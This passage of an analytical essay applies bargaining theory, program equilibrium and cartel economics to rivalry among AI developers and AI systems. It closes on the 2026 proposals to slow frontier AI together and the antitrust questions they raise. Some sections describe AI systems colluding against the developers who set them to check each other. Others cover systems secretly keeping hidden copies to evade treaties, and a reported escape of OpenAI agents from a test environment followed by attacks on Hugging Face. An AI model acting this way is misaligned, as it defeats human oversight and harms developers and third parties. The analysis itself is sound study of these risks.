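Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private information and a motive to bluff about it, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

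### Bluffing

Suppose A does not know whether a fight would use up 10 or 40 units of B's resources, and thinks both equally likely. Each side is equally likely to win, and fighting would use up 10 units of A's own resources. If A demands 60 units, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if fighting would use up 40 of its units. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect to end up with 40 on average. The larger demand gives A an average of 65, so A makes it and accepts a 50% risk of a fight. B could announce that it would use up only 10 units, but it would want A to believe that even if the true number were 40, so A has no reason to believe it.

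Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. He had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than the Russians had about Japan's, and Japanese leaders also knew how much their own army had improved. They were willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but they could not convince Russia that it was overestimating its chances. The Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them prevent it. Ten years later, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders similarly discounted Russia's warnings that it would fight for Serbia.

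Private information makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Private information also explains long wars poorly, because fighting reveals what each side can do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell adds that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. A government with better information can find that it would rather fight its opponent than satisfy it.

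### Promises that the stronger side would break

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since governments can usually add money or concessions on other matters. Chips and megawatts are easy to divide and to price. Sole control of the world's only advanced chip factory might be harder to divide, but two rivals could still toss a coin for it. If the prize is worth 100, and a fight would give each rival an even chance of winning it but leave each 10 worse off, the toss is worth 50 to each and the fight only 40. But once the toss is over, the loser can expect 40 from fighting and nothing from keeping its word. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, meaning that an actor cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break.

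A commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Suppose a resource yields 1 unit in each of two periods. If A attacks now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both units but will lose 0.1 by fighting, so it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.2.

B expects only 0.3 from a war now, so to avoid one it could offer A the whole yield of the first period and 0.6 of the second. A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4, which is better for both than war. But in the second period B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.4. The most A can count on from peace is therefore 1 now and 0.3 later, or 1.3, which is less than it expects from war, so it attacks.

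| A's odds if it waits | Cost of war to each side | A's payoff from attacking now | Most that peace can give A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | A attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace is possible |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Peace is possible |

Powell's general condition for such a war is that power shifts by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the first row, waiting raises B's expected payoff from fighting by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves the two sides only 0.2 in combined war costs. A slow decline is therefore much less dangerous than a sudden one. A developer whose rival is about to connect several gigawatts at once has more reason to act than one whose rival will add the same amount over ten years.

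A attacks because it expects poor terms once B is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack in the second period. B could prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength, for example by handing over enough compute to keep A's odds above 0.4. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" in the same way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

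Rivals may also refuse a concession because it would strengthen the other side in later negotiations. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. Compute would also strengthen whoever received it. However, Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the balance of power abruptly. Rivals could transfer chips a few thousand at a time and stop if either side broke the agreement. A trained model is harder to transfer in stages, because a partial copy is of little use and nobody can take back a complete one.

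An advantage in striking first can also rule out every stable bargain. Suppose two rivals are dividing 100 units, whoever attacks first wins them all 65% of the time, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Each side can then expect 55 units from a surprise attack, so no division gives both of them enough to keep the peace. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment does not help, because the victim may not survive to carry it out. Fearon thought this problem had rarely caused wars by itself. It might matter more between AI systems if a cyberattack could disable an unprepared rival.

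Keeping the peace may also take a lot of resources. If two rivals each use 3 units a year to guard against the other, each uses 30 over ten years of peace. A war that used 20 and removed the threat could look like the better option, at least to the side more likely to win it. They would save even more by agreeing to stop guarding against each other, but neither could rely on the other to stop.

### Japan in 1941

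In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off its oil, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar restrictions. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America. Its reserves would last roughly two years, or less if it went to war. The United States was also building a much larger navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American tonnage in 1941 to 30% by 1944. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and within a few months it had seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

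Japan's position was getting worse every month, as A's does in the two-period example. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. American officials drafted a three-month truce on similar lines, but then dropped it and demanded that Japan withdraw from China as well. Even if both governments had signed the truce, Japan would have depended on a supplier that could cut it off again, and the United States would have supplied fuel to a navy that might later attack it.

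The model leaves out much of what happened. It assumes an attacker that will probably win, but few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war. They hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate, and they seriously misjudged American resolve. Part of Japan's decline was also caused by a deliberate American policy that Washington could have reversed. And the model treats each side as a single actor, although Japan's army had fought in China for four years and would not accept a withdrawal that some civilian leaders might have considered.

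Unlike oil, chips are not consumed by use, so a developer cut off from new ones could keep running its old ones for years. But if the world's stock of compute tripled again in a year, that developer would lose two-thirds of its share. Japanese planners expected their fleet to lose a smaller proportion of its relative strength over three years. An embargo on chips could therefore create pressure to act sooner, even though it would not stop the developer from operating.

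### Programs that read each other

Even where no court can enforce promises, AI systems might be able to commit to them, because a program can show a rival the instructions that determine what it will do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both expand. Tennenholtz's proposed program would hold back if the other program is an exact copy of itself and expand otherwise. If both developers submit this program, both hold back. If A submits any other program, B's program expands, and A can earn at most 1. Neither gains by changing its program alone, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium even though they play only once.

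Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others cannot prevent it from getting, which is 1 in this example. In one such agreement, A expands half the time and B always holds back, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would prefer equal treatment but would get less by breaking the agreement. Rivals that read each other's code can therefore enforce an agreement, but that does not determine which one they reach.

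The exact-copy rule is fragile because a program in C++ and one in Python defect against each other even if they are equivalent, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The paper's remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of *S* would cause both to cooperate, making *S* true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove this about *S* can also prove *S* itself, so both programs find a proof. The paper extends the theorem to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

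Large AI models are too complicated for such proofs at present. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without running the simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which both programs then copy. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only 5% of the time.

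This method could work between systems that neither side can interpret, but it becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a program with two opponents has to simulate both of them, and each simulation can start two more. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping without simulating its opponents, it starts 1.9 simulations on average, so there would be about 600 at the tenth level. So a simple rule that works for two AI developers may fail for three.

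Systems may also learn to cooperate without seeing each other's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled programs with partial information, such as a few test answers or the fact that both belong to the same family of models. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. Cooperation also became more common when successful programs replaced unsuccessful ones. Duclaux and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger, because two AI systems assigned to check each other for developers could use the same information to collude against the developers.

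People have weaker versions of these devices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a shop that promises to match any competitor's price. Competitors then know that cutting prices will win them no customers, so prices can stay at the monopoly level. A conditional promise can help rivals avoid a damaging fight even when the result is bad for others.

### Merging two systems into one

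Two AI systems could build a successor that pursues a mix of their goals, then hand their resources to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake" in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Such a merger removes the commitment problem because neither system remains as a separate actor that could grow stronger and break the agreement.

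The parties would have to choose how much weight to give each goal, and stronger systems would presumably demand more weight for theirs. Suppose that A wants to calculate digits of pi, B wants to cure diseases, and their successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If each system's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on its goal, so that every doubling adds the same amount, the successor does best by spending 60% of the resources on pi and 40% on medicine. If each system instead values every additional unit equally, a unit spent on pi always counts for 0.6 and a unit spent on medicine for 0.4, so the successor would spend everything on pi. B would reject those terms and insist on a fixed share of the resources.

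A merger reduces the number of actors by agreement. If the last two powerful systems merged, they would form a singleton without using force. The singleton would have no reason to care about people unless one of the original systems did.

### Hidden code and hidden copies

All these agreements require proof that a system runs the code it shows, because it could display a peaceful program and run another. A tamper-resistant chip might certify which program was running, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker. For a large neural network, even this proof would not be enough, because nobody can yet read the network's weights and reliably predict what it will do.

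A system could also hand most of its resources to a merged successor while secretly keeping one copy of itself on rented chips elsewhere. Checking that a treaty covers every copy would be nearly impossible, but checking every large data centre may be enough, because a hidden copy with little compute can do little work. A copy that could break into other computers would be harder to contain.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examined whether capable AI systems would overcome such obstacles and found some grounds for optimism. Unlike Japan in 1904, two AI systems could each make a copy of themselves and let the copies inspect each other in isolation. The copies would report only what was needed to reach a bargain, so neither side would reveal a weakness that the other could exploit.

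But systems might become able to start a destructive war well before they could build transparent successors. Even systems that could build such successors might delay, because the work would take time and let a rival get ahead. Very advanced systems could also be too complex to verify, if the only way to learn how willing one was to fight was to run resource-intensive simulations of it. The period when AI systems first become powerful therefore looks more dangerous than a later period, when they have had time to develop these methods.

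*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to conflict between AI and people and is more pessimistic. People find it hard to measure AI capabilities and interpret AI systems, and the balance of power between AI and people could shift quickly. Being able to inspect copies might help AI systems reach agreements with each other that exclude people.

### Races to commit first

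A reliable way to make commitments can itself cause a fight. In the earlier example, A and B could divide 100 units in any way that gave each between 40 and 60. Suppose each can bind itself in advance to demand either 55 or 45. If one demands 55 and the other 45, both get what they asked for. If both demand 45, they split the remaining 10 and get 50 each. If both commit to 55, they fight and expect 40 each.

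A does better by demanding 55 if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that B will do the same. If B thinks the same about A, both commit to demanding 55 and they fight, although both would have preferred an equal split. Whoever commits first, and makes sure that the other notices, gets 55. This creates a commitment race, in which each has a reason to commit before it has learned much about its rival or thought carefully about the consequences.

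Transparency does not fully solve the problem, because a system may have to commit before it can see what the other has committed to. Clifton suggests adding a fallback under which systems with incompatible commitments start a second round of bargaining instead of fighting. The second round could fail in the same way, but each extra round gives them another chance to agree. He also warns that a modest improvement in the ability to commit could make matters worse, because a system whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

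Some systems might want to fight. Clifton describes spiteful systems, which value a rival's losses, and unforgiving ones, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept a settlement they dislike. He considers extreme forms of these preferences unlikely, but milder forms still narrow the range of acceptable bargains. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by lowering its opponents' scores as well as by raising its own.

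### Whether fast growth makes sharing cheap

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argued that rivals could become much less interested in fighting over shares if they expected enormous growth. If AI soon multiplied the world's resources by a thousand, anyone with even a modest share would be far richer than today, and a war could destroy the growth. His 2024 essay of the same name compares a 50% expansion of resources with a thousandfold one.

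The argument depends on how much an actor values additional resources. Suppose A and B have 50 units each and expect the total to grow. A can share the larger total equally or try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the conflict prevents the growth and A is left with its original 50 units. The table shows the chance of success A would need for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Growth of total resources | If A's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources | If A values each unit equally |
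|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

With logarithmic satisfaction and thousandfold growth, an equal share raises A's satisfaction by ln(1,000) = 6.9, and 90% of the total raises it by ln(1,800) = 7.5. Trying to take 90% therefore risks a gain of 6.9 for an extra 0.6. As growth increases, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt approaches 100%. For an actor that values each unit equally, the required chance never rises above 56%, because 90% of any total is worth 1.8 times as much as half of it. Drexler's argument is therefore strong for people, who mostly care less about a second fortune than the first, but much weaker for a system that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible.

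Drexler also assumes the actors make one decision about the whole expansion. If resources grow by 50% at a time and the actors bargain anew at each step, the required chance stays at 41% for the logarithmic actor, and the temptation returns every time. He recognises that growth does less to satisfy a desire for status and that the wish for power over others remains a problem. His case also requires each side to be able to defend itself against a richer neighbour. He believes this is achievable but leaves the details to later work.

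Rapid growth can also make the commitment problem worse. In the two-period example, suppose the resource yields 10 in the second period instead of 1, with the same odds and cost of war. If A values each unit equally, it expects 8.7 from attacking now and at most 3.1 from waiting. Growth therefore raises the advantage of attacking from 0.2 to 5.6. An actor with logarithmic satisfaction would be more cautious, and would not attack at all if defeat left it with nothing. Growth makes peace more attractive when both sides can count on a share of it, but it strengthens the reason to fight now when one side expects to be too weak to claim its share later.

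## Restraint among a few rivals, from shared limits to cartels

Rivals that cannot make binding agreements may still keep a promise if they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now. For example, two developers that compete every year can each threaten to abandon restraint permanently if the other cheats. This threat deters cheating only if both developers care enough about later years and would notice the cheating, and it works better between two developers than among ten.

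### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published a proof. If the same actors meet repeatedly with no known end and care enough about the future, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each actor more than the others could limit it to. The discount factor, *δ*, measures how much they care. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. An actor with a yearly factor of 0.9 values 100 next year as much as 90 today.

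Let *M* be a firm's yearly profit while everyone holds back, *D* its profit in the year it cheats, and *P* its yearly profit once the others have retaliated by returning to ordinary competition. Cheating gains *D* − *M* once and loses *M* − *P* in every later year, and those losses are worth (*M* − *P*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Restraint therefore holds if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *M*)/(*D* − *P*)

In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, *D* was 5, *M* was 3 and *P* was 1, so for restraint to last, each developer had to give next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's.

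Cournot's model supplies the three profits for firms that restrain their output. As in the entry example, customers stop buying at a price 100 above unit cost, and each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. A single seller earns the most, 2,500, by selling 50 units at a margin of 50. Two firms that act as one sell 25 units each and earn 1,250 each. If B sticks to its 25 units, A's margin is 75 minus the number of units A sells, so A cheats most profitably by selling 37.5 units at a margin of 37.5, which earns it 1,406. After that, both firms return to competition and earn 1,111 each a year. The threshold is (1,406 − 1,250)/(1,406 − 1,111), which is 9/17, or 0.53.

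For *n* identical firms the same steps give

*δ* ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Firms | Profit with restraint | Profit while cheating | Profit under competition | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,406 | 1,111 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 625 | 977 | 400 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 500 | 900 | 278 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 250 | 756 | 83 | 0.75 |

When two firms agree to hold back, cheating raises either firm's profit by only an eighth, while one of ten firms can triple its profit for a year. Fewer actors can therefore make cooperation easier, including when high fixed costs have left few firms in a market, though that cooperation may not be good for anyone else.

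Firms in a settled industry can meet these thresholds easily. A company that discounts money at about 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.9, which is high enough to sustain restraint among even ten firms. AI may be less settled. If developers also see a 30% chance each year that one of them will pull so far ahead that retaliation no longer matters, their effective factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is enough for four firms but not for five. With a 50% chance, the factor is 0.45, which is too low even for two.

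The calculation also assumes that the punishment will be carried out. In the two-firm case, retaliating costs a firm 139 a year, so after a breach both firms have a reason to forgive and resume cooperating. A firm that foresees this is less deterred from cheating.

### What restraint needs besides patience

The economist George Stigler thought secret price-cutting was the main difficulty for any cartel, but detection need not be very good. If firms detect cheating with a fixed probability each year and never raise false alarms, two Cournot firms with a discount factor of 0.9 will restrain their output when that probability is at least 12.5%, and ten will when it is at least 34%. With the lower factor of 0.63, two firms need at least 66%. False alarms raise these thresholds because firms then punish each other when no one has cheated.

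Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power use fairly well from grid metering and satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell what the chips are computing, since a campus can draw similar amounts of power when training a model and when answering customers. Even total compute is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is so wide that a developer could exceed a limit by a third and still be within the range. Outsiders also can't detect better training methods from power use. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, a developer that respects a cap on training compute still gets the equivalent of a run three times as large.

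Cloud companies are better placed to notice cheating, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. But some of these cloud companies are also rivals. ProMarket points out that Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips and holds stakes in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave. A supplier in that position could enforce a limit by withholding chips from any company that broke it, much as Standard Oil kept each railroad to its share of the oil traffic.

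Punishment can be quick if the agreement limits only training. A developer that has kept its chips can start a run within days of learning that a rival has cheated, though it has to take those chips away from customers. It then trails by however long the cheating went unnoticed, which could be a whole generation of models, since training runs take three to six months. If the agreement instead bars new data centres, the victim of cheating would need about two years to catch up, but it could see the building site long before the first chip arrived. Restraint is also harder to sustain when the gain from cheating is larger. If expanding alone were worth 20 to developer A instead of 5, the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma would rise from 0.5 to 0.89.

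Restraint also attracts newcomers. In the entry model with a fixed cost of 400, a fifth firm stays out while the other four compete. If the four hold their combined sales to 50 units, a newcomer can earn 625 and will enter. In AI, the newcomers already exist. Openly available models are at most about a year behind, so a one-year pause among the leaders alone would let many followers catch up. The leaders have begun to work on this problem. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to stop Chinese competitors from training on their models' answers. By making it harder for followers to catch up, this would help either a joint slowdown or a cartel last.

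### The claim that computing power favours collusion

If cheating is hard to detect because the data are complicated, better computers might make cartels more stable. Maymin (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*. P is the set of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check that fast. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP cannot be solved that fast (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

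In Maymin's model, firms sell many products while demand shifts in ways that no firm observes directly. If a firm's sales look odd, either a rival cheated on the collusion or demand changed. To rule out a change in demand, the firm may have to search every combination of conditions. Thirty on-or-off conditions give about a billion combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. Maymin proves that this detection problem is at least as hard as any in NP. If P = NP, patient firms could solve it and sustain collusion. If not, he argues, each firm has a profitable way to cheat that its rivals cannot tell from honest behaviour, and prices fall to the competitive level. He expects AI to move markets from competition, through a phase of intermittent price wars, to stable collusion.

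The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The half about competition needs an extra assumption, that the detection problem is hard in the cases that arise in practice as well as in the worst case. Maymin acknowledges this and argues that most complex markets satisfy the assumption. A more serious difficulty is that his firms can see every price their rivals charged, so two firms that agree on a fixed price can each check whether the other charged it without any hard computation. Even in his proof that detection is hard, all the firms agree to charge a common price, so checking the list of prices would expose a cheat. Maymin concedes that firms might sustain partial collusion with simple rules such as matching the leader's price, but he expects such rules to fail in complicated markets. They may well fail to produce the most profitable cartel possible, though a less profitable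 cartel can still overcharge its customers for years.

Extra chips also do little to solve this kind of problem directly. If each new condition doubles the work, a firm with three times the compute can handle fewer than two more conditions. AI would more plausibly help by guessing well whether a rival has cheated, and Maymin shows that patient firms can sustain much of the collusive profit if they classify cheating correctly more than half the time. But if good guesses are enough, computational hardness never protected competition much. A firm with more compute can also hide its own cheating better.

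The evidence suggests that access to information matters more than computing power. Maymin cites a study that found margins about 9% higher at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. German stations have had to report their prices to a public database since 2013, so their rivals could already see any price cut. American courts have split over hotels that used common pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived a case against Atlantic City casinos because they had allegedly fed the software current, nonpublic data on prices and occupancy. For AI developers, a faster computer is unlikely to reveal what a rival is training inside a closed building, but an authorized inspector might.

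### Shared pastures and private chips

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets its full value but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that only private ownership or coercion could prevent this.

Cournot's model of competing firms also applies to this pasture. If each cow yields 100 minus the total number of cows, a single owner would keep 50 cows and earn 2,500. Two independent herders would earn 2,222 in total, four would earn 1,600, nine would earn 900, and 99 would earn only 99. Herders who agree to keep fewer cows behave just like firms that agree to sell less, but the effect on outsiders differs. When firms cut output, their customers pay more, whereas keeping fewer cows may hurt only a few buyers of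 milk.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided Hardin's tragedy without private ownership or an outside ruler. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight design principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share. Such communities define who may use the resource, fit their rules to local conditions, and give users a say in changing them. Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Disputes are cheap to settle, the government lets the users organise themselves, and large systems are made up of smaller ones.

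Her small first penalties differ from the permanent retaliation in the folk theorem. If people sometimes break a rule by accident or under pressure, a small penalty lets the arrangement continue, while permanent retaliation would end it at the first violation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises later models in which users acting independently also preserve a renewable resource, if they give enough weight to future periods.

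A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to keep users out of, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Some of what compute depends on fits this definition, though most compute itself does not.

| Resource | Who can keep users out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The owner | Private |
| A power plant built for one data centre | The owner | Private |
| New grid connections | The grid operator and the state | Rationed by a public authority |
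| The grid's reserve in an emergency | Almost nobody, once users have a connection | Common pool, unless the operator can disconnect them |
| Groundwater for cooling | Often nobody, where each landowner may pump freely | Common pool |

An hour of unused chip time can't be saved for later, whereas fish left in the sea can breed. Heavy use of chips today therefore doesn't shrink tomorrow's supply, and Hardin's account of gradual ruin doesn't apply to them. It applies much better to the Texas connection queue, where duplicate requests make everyone else wait longer. The state now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, which is a step towards Ostrom's principle of defining who may use a resource.

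### Achnacarry, East Texas and OPEC

In 1928 the heads of Royal Dutch Shell, Anglo-Persian and Standard Oil of New Jersey met at Achnacarry Castle in Scotland after a costly price war in India. They agreed to keep their existing market shares, use each other's facilities and add new ones only as demand required. They excluded the United States because of its competition law.

The agreement should have been easy to keep judging only by the number of firms, since three Cournot firms need a discount factor of only 0.57. But it soon faced competition from American exporters, Romania and the Soviet Union, which kept selling outside it, and in 1930 a driller found the giant East Texas field. The companies replaced their worldwide plan with a series of local agreements between 1930 and 1934. These worked unevenly, although a later Swedish inquiry found that managers in Sweden were still meeting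 to manage market shares in the late 1930s.

The East Texas oil field was a common-pool resource in the strict sense. Thousands of wells drew on one reservoir, and a neighbour could pump whatever a landowner left in the ground. Oil that had sold for about a dollar a barrel in 1930 at times sold for 15 cents or less in 1931, and the rush to pump lowered the underground pressure that brought the oil up. The Texas Railroad Commission set a quota for each well, and the governor sent the National Guard to enforce a shutdown. Smuggling continued until a federal law of 1935 banned the shipment of illegally produced oil across state lines. The quotas saved oil that careless pumping would have left stranded, but they also kept prices up for decades, as a cartel would. They worked because a public authority could punish producers who had never agreed to them.

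The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has had output quotas since 1982 but no such authority over its members. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated in 2014 that members had exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. The quotas may still have had some effect, since members might have pumped even more without them. But Colgan also found little sign that joining OPEC made a country produce less.

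Saudi Arabia at first made up for the others' cheating by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up and raised output again, and the price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10 within months. The economists James Griffin and William Neilson interpreted the reversal as a switch to tit for tat, in which the Saudis tolerated small breaches and punished large ones. In March 2020, when Russia refused to join a further cut, Saudi Arabia again flooded the market. The two countries agreed on a record cut a month later, although the pandemic's collapse in demand had given both another reason to settle.

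Saudi Arabia could punish countries that pumped too much because it had idle wells that it could turn on in weeks. Oil left underground can still be sold in ten years, but chips that a developer leaves idle as a similar threat become obsolete. Cheating is also worth more in AI, because a developer that trains too much may get a model that helps it build the next one, while a country that pumps too much only earns extra money for a while.

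### The 2026 calls to slow down together

The case for pacing AI development resembles Hardin's argument. Each developer gains the full advantage of moving faster, while everyone shares the danger of an accident. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides.

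In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). That month about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then unilaterally paused some of its training.

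In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on September 12 for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that each developer give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments later seek a deal with authoritarian states. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the limits could cover the amount of training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chip sales and protection against model theft. These measures would keep the most important outsiders behind while the leaders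 hold back.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to adopt embedded evaluators. Musk also endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). His version would give more time for testing, but it would not slow the race inside the laboratories, and customers would get less. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the proposal. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix unsafe models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That incentive is strong when the danger is to the buyer, but much weaker when it is to third parties such as Hugging Face.

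The concrete promises so far are mainly about admitting evaluators, which each company can do without an agreement with its rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi counts five principles that Amodei regards as a minimum, including a speed limit, but objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so pushing others to race.

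Critics regard such an agreement as a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The developers' motives are hard to determine, because a slowdown would save money even for a developer that sincerely fears an accident. The effect on outsiders depends more on what the developers agree to limit than on their motives.

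A limit on training would free chips to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, so halving its research compute would give it 50% more to serve customers. Prices might then fall, although customers would wait longer for better models. Lower training costs could also leave room for more firms, as a lower fixed cost does in the entry model. An agreement to build fewer data centres would instead make compute scarcer for everyone. So would an agreement on prices or customers, which has no obvious safety argument.

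The cost of compliance could cancel the benefit to small firms. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If a rule required every developer to spend $200 million a year on evaluation, few newcomers could afford it. An evaluator paid that much by its client also has a reason to keep the client happy, whereas Ostrom's monitors answered to everyone who shared the resource.

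### Whether competition law permits a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output normally fall into this group, and a joint pause could look like one.

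Felstead ranks the designs by legal risk. If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a developer that pauses alone loses its place to a rival. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, are easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. A formal pact is the riskiest because the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make it work would also prove an agreement in court. A credible safety pact cannot hide these terms as a secret cartel might, because rivals must be able to check them.

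Good motives may not make an agreement among rivals legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI agreements can be defended, because those that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and the law already protects restraints that serve a legitimate joint project. However, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. By that precedent, developers could share safety methods but could not agree to limit how safe they make their systems.

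On September 18, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, but contend that the public endorsements of Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence of an agreement looks thin, since Musk publicly doubted that research would slow at all. The suit may still discourage the companies from agreeing on anything more definite.

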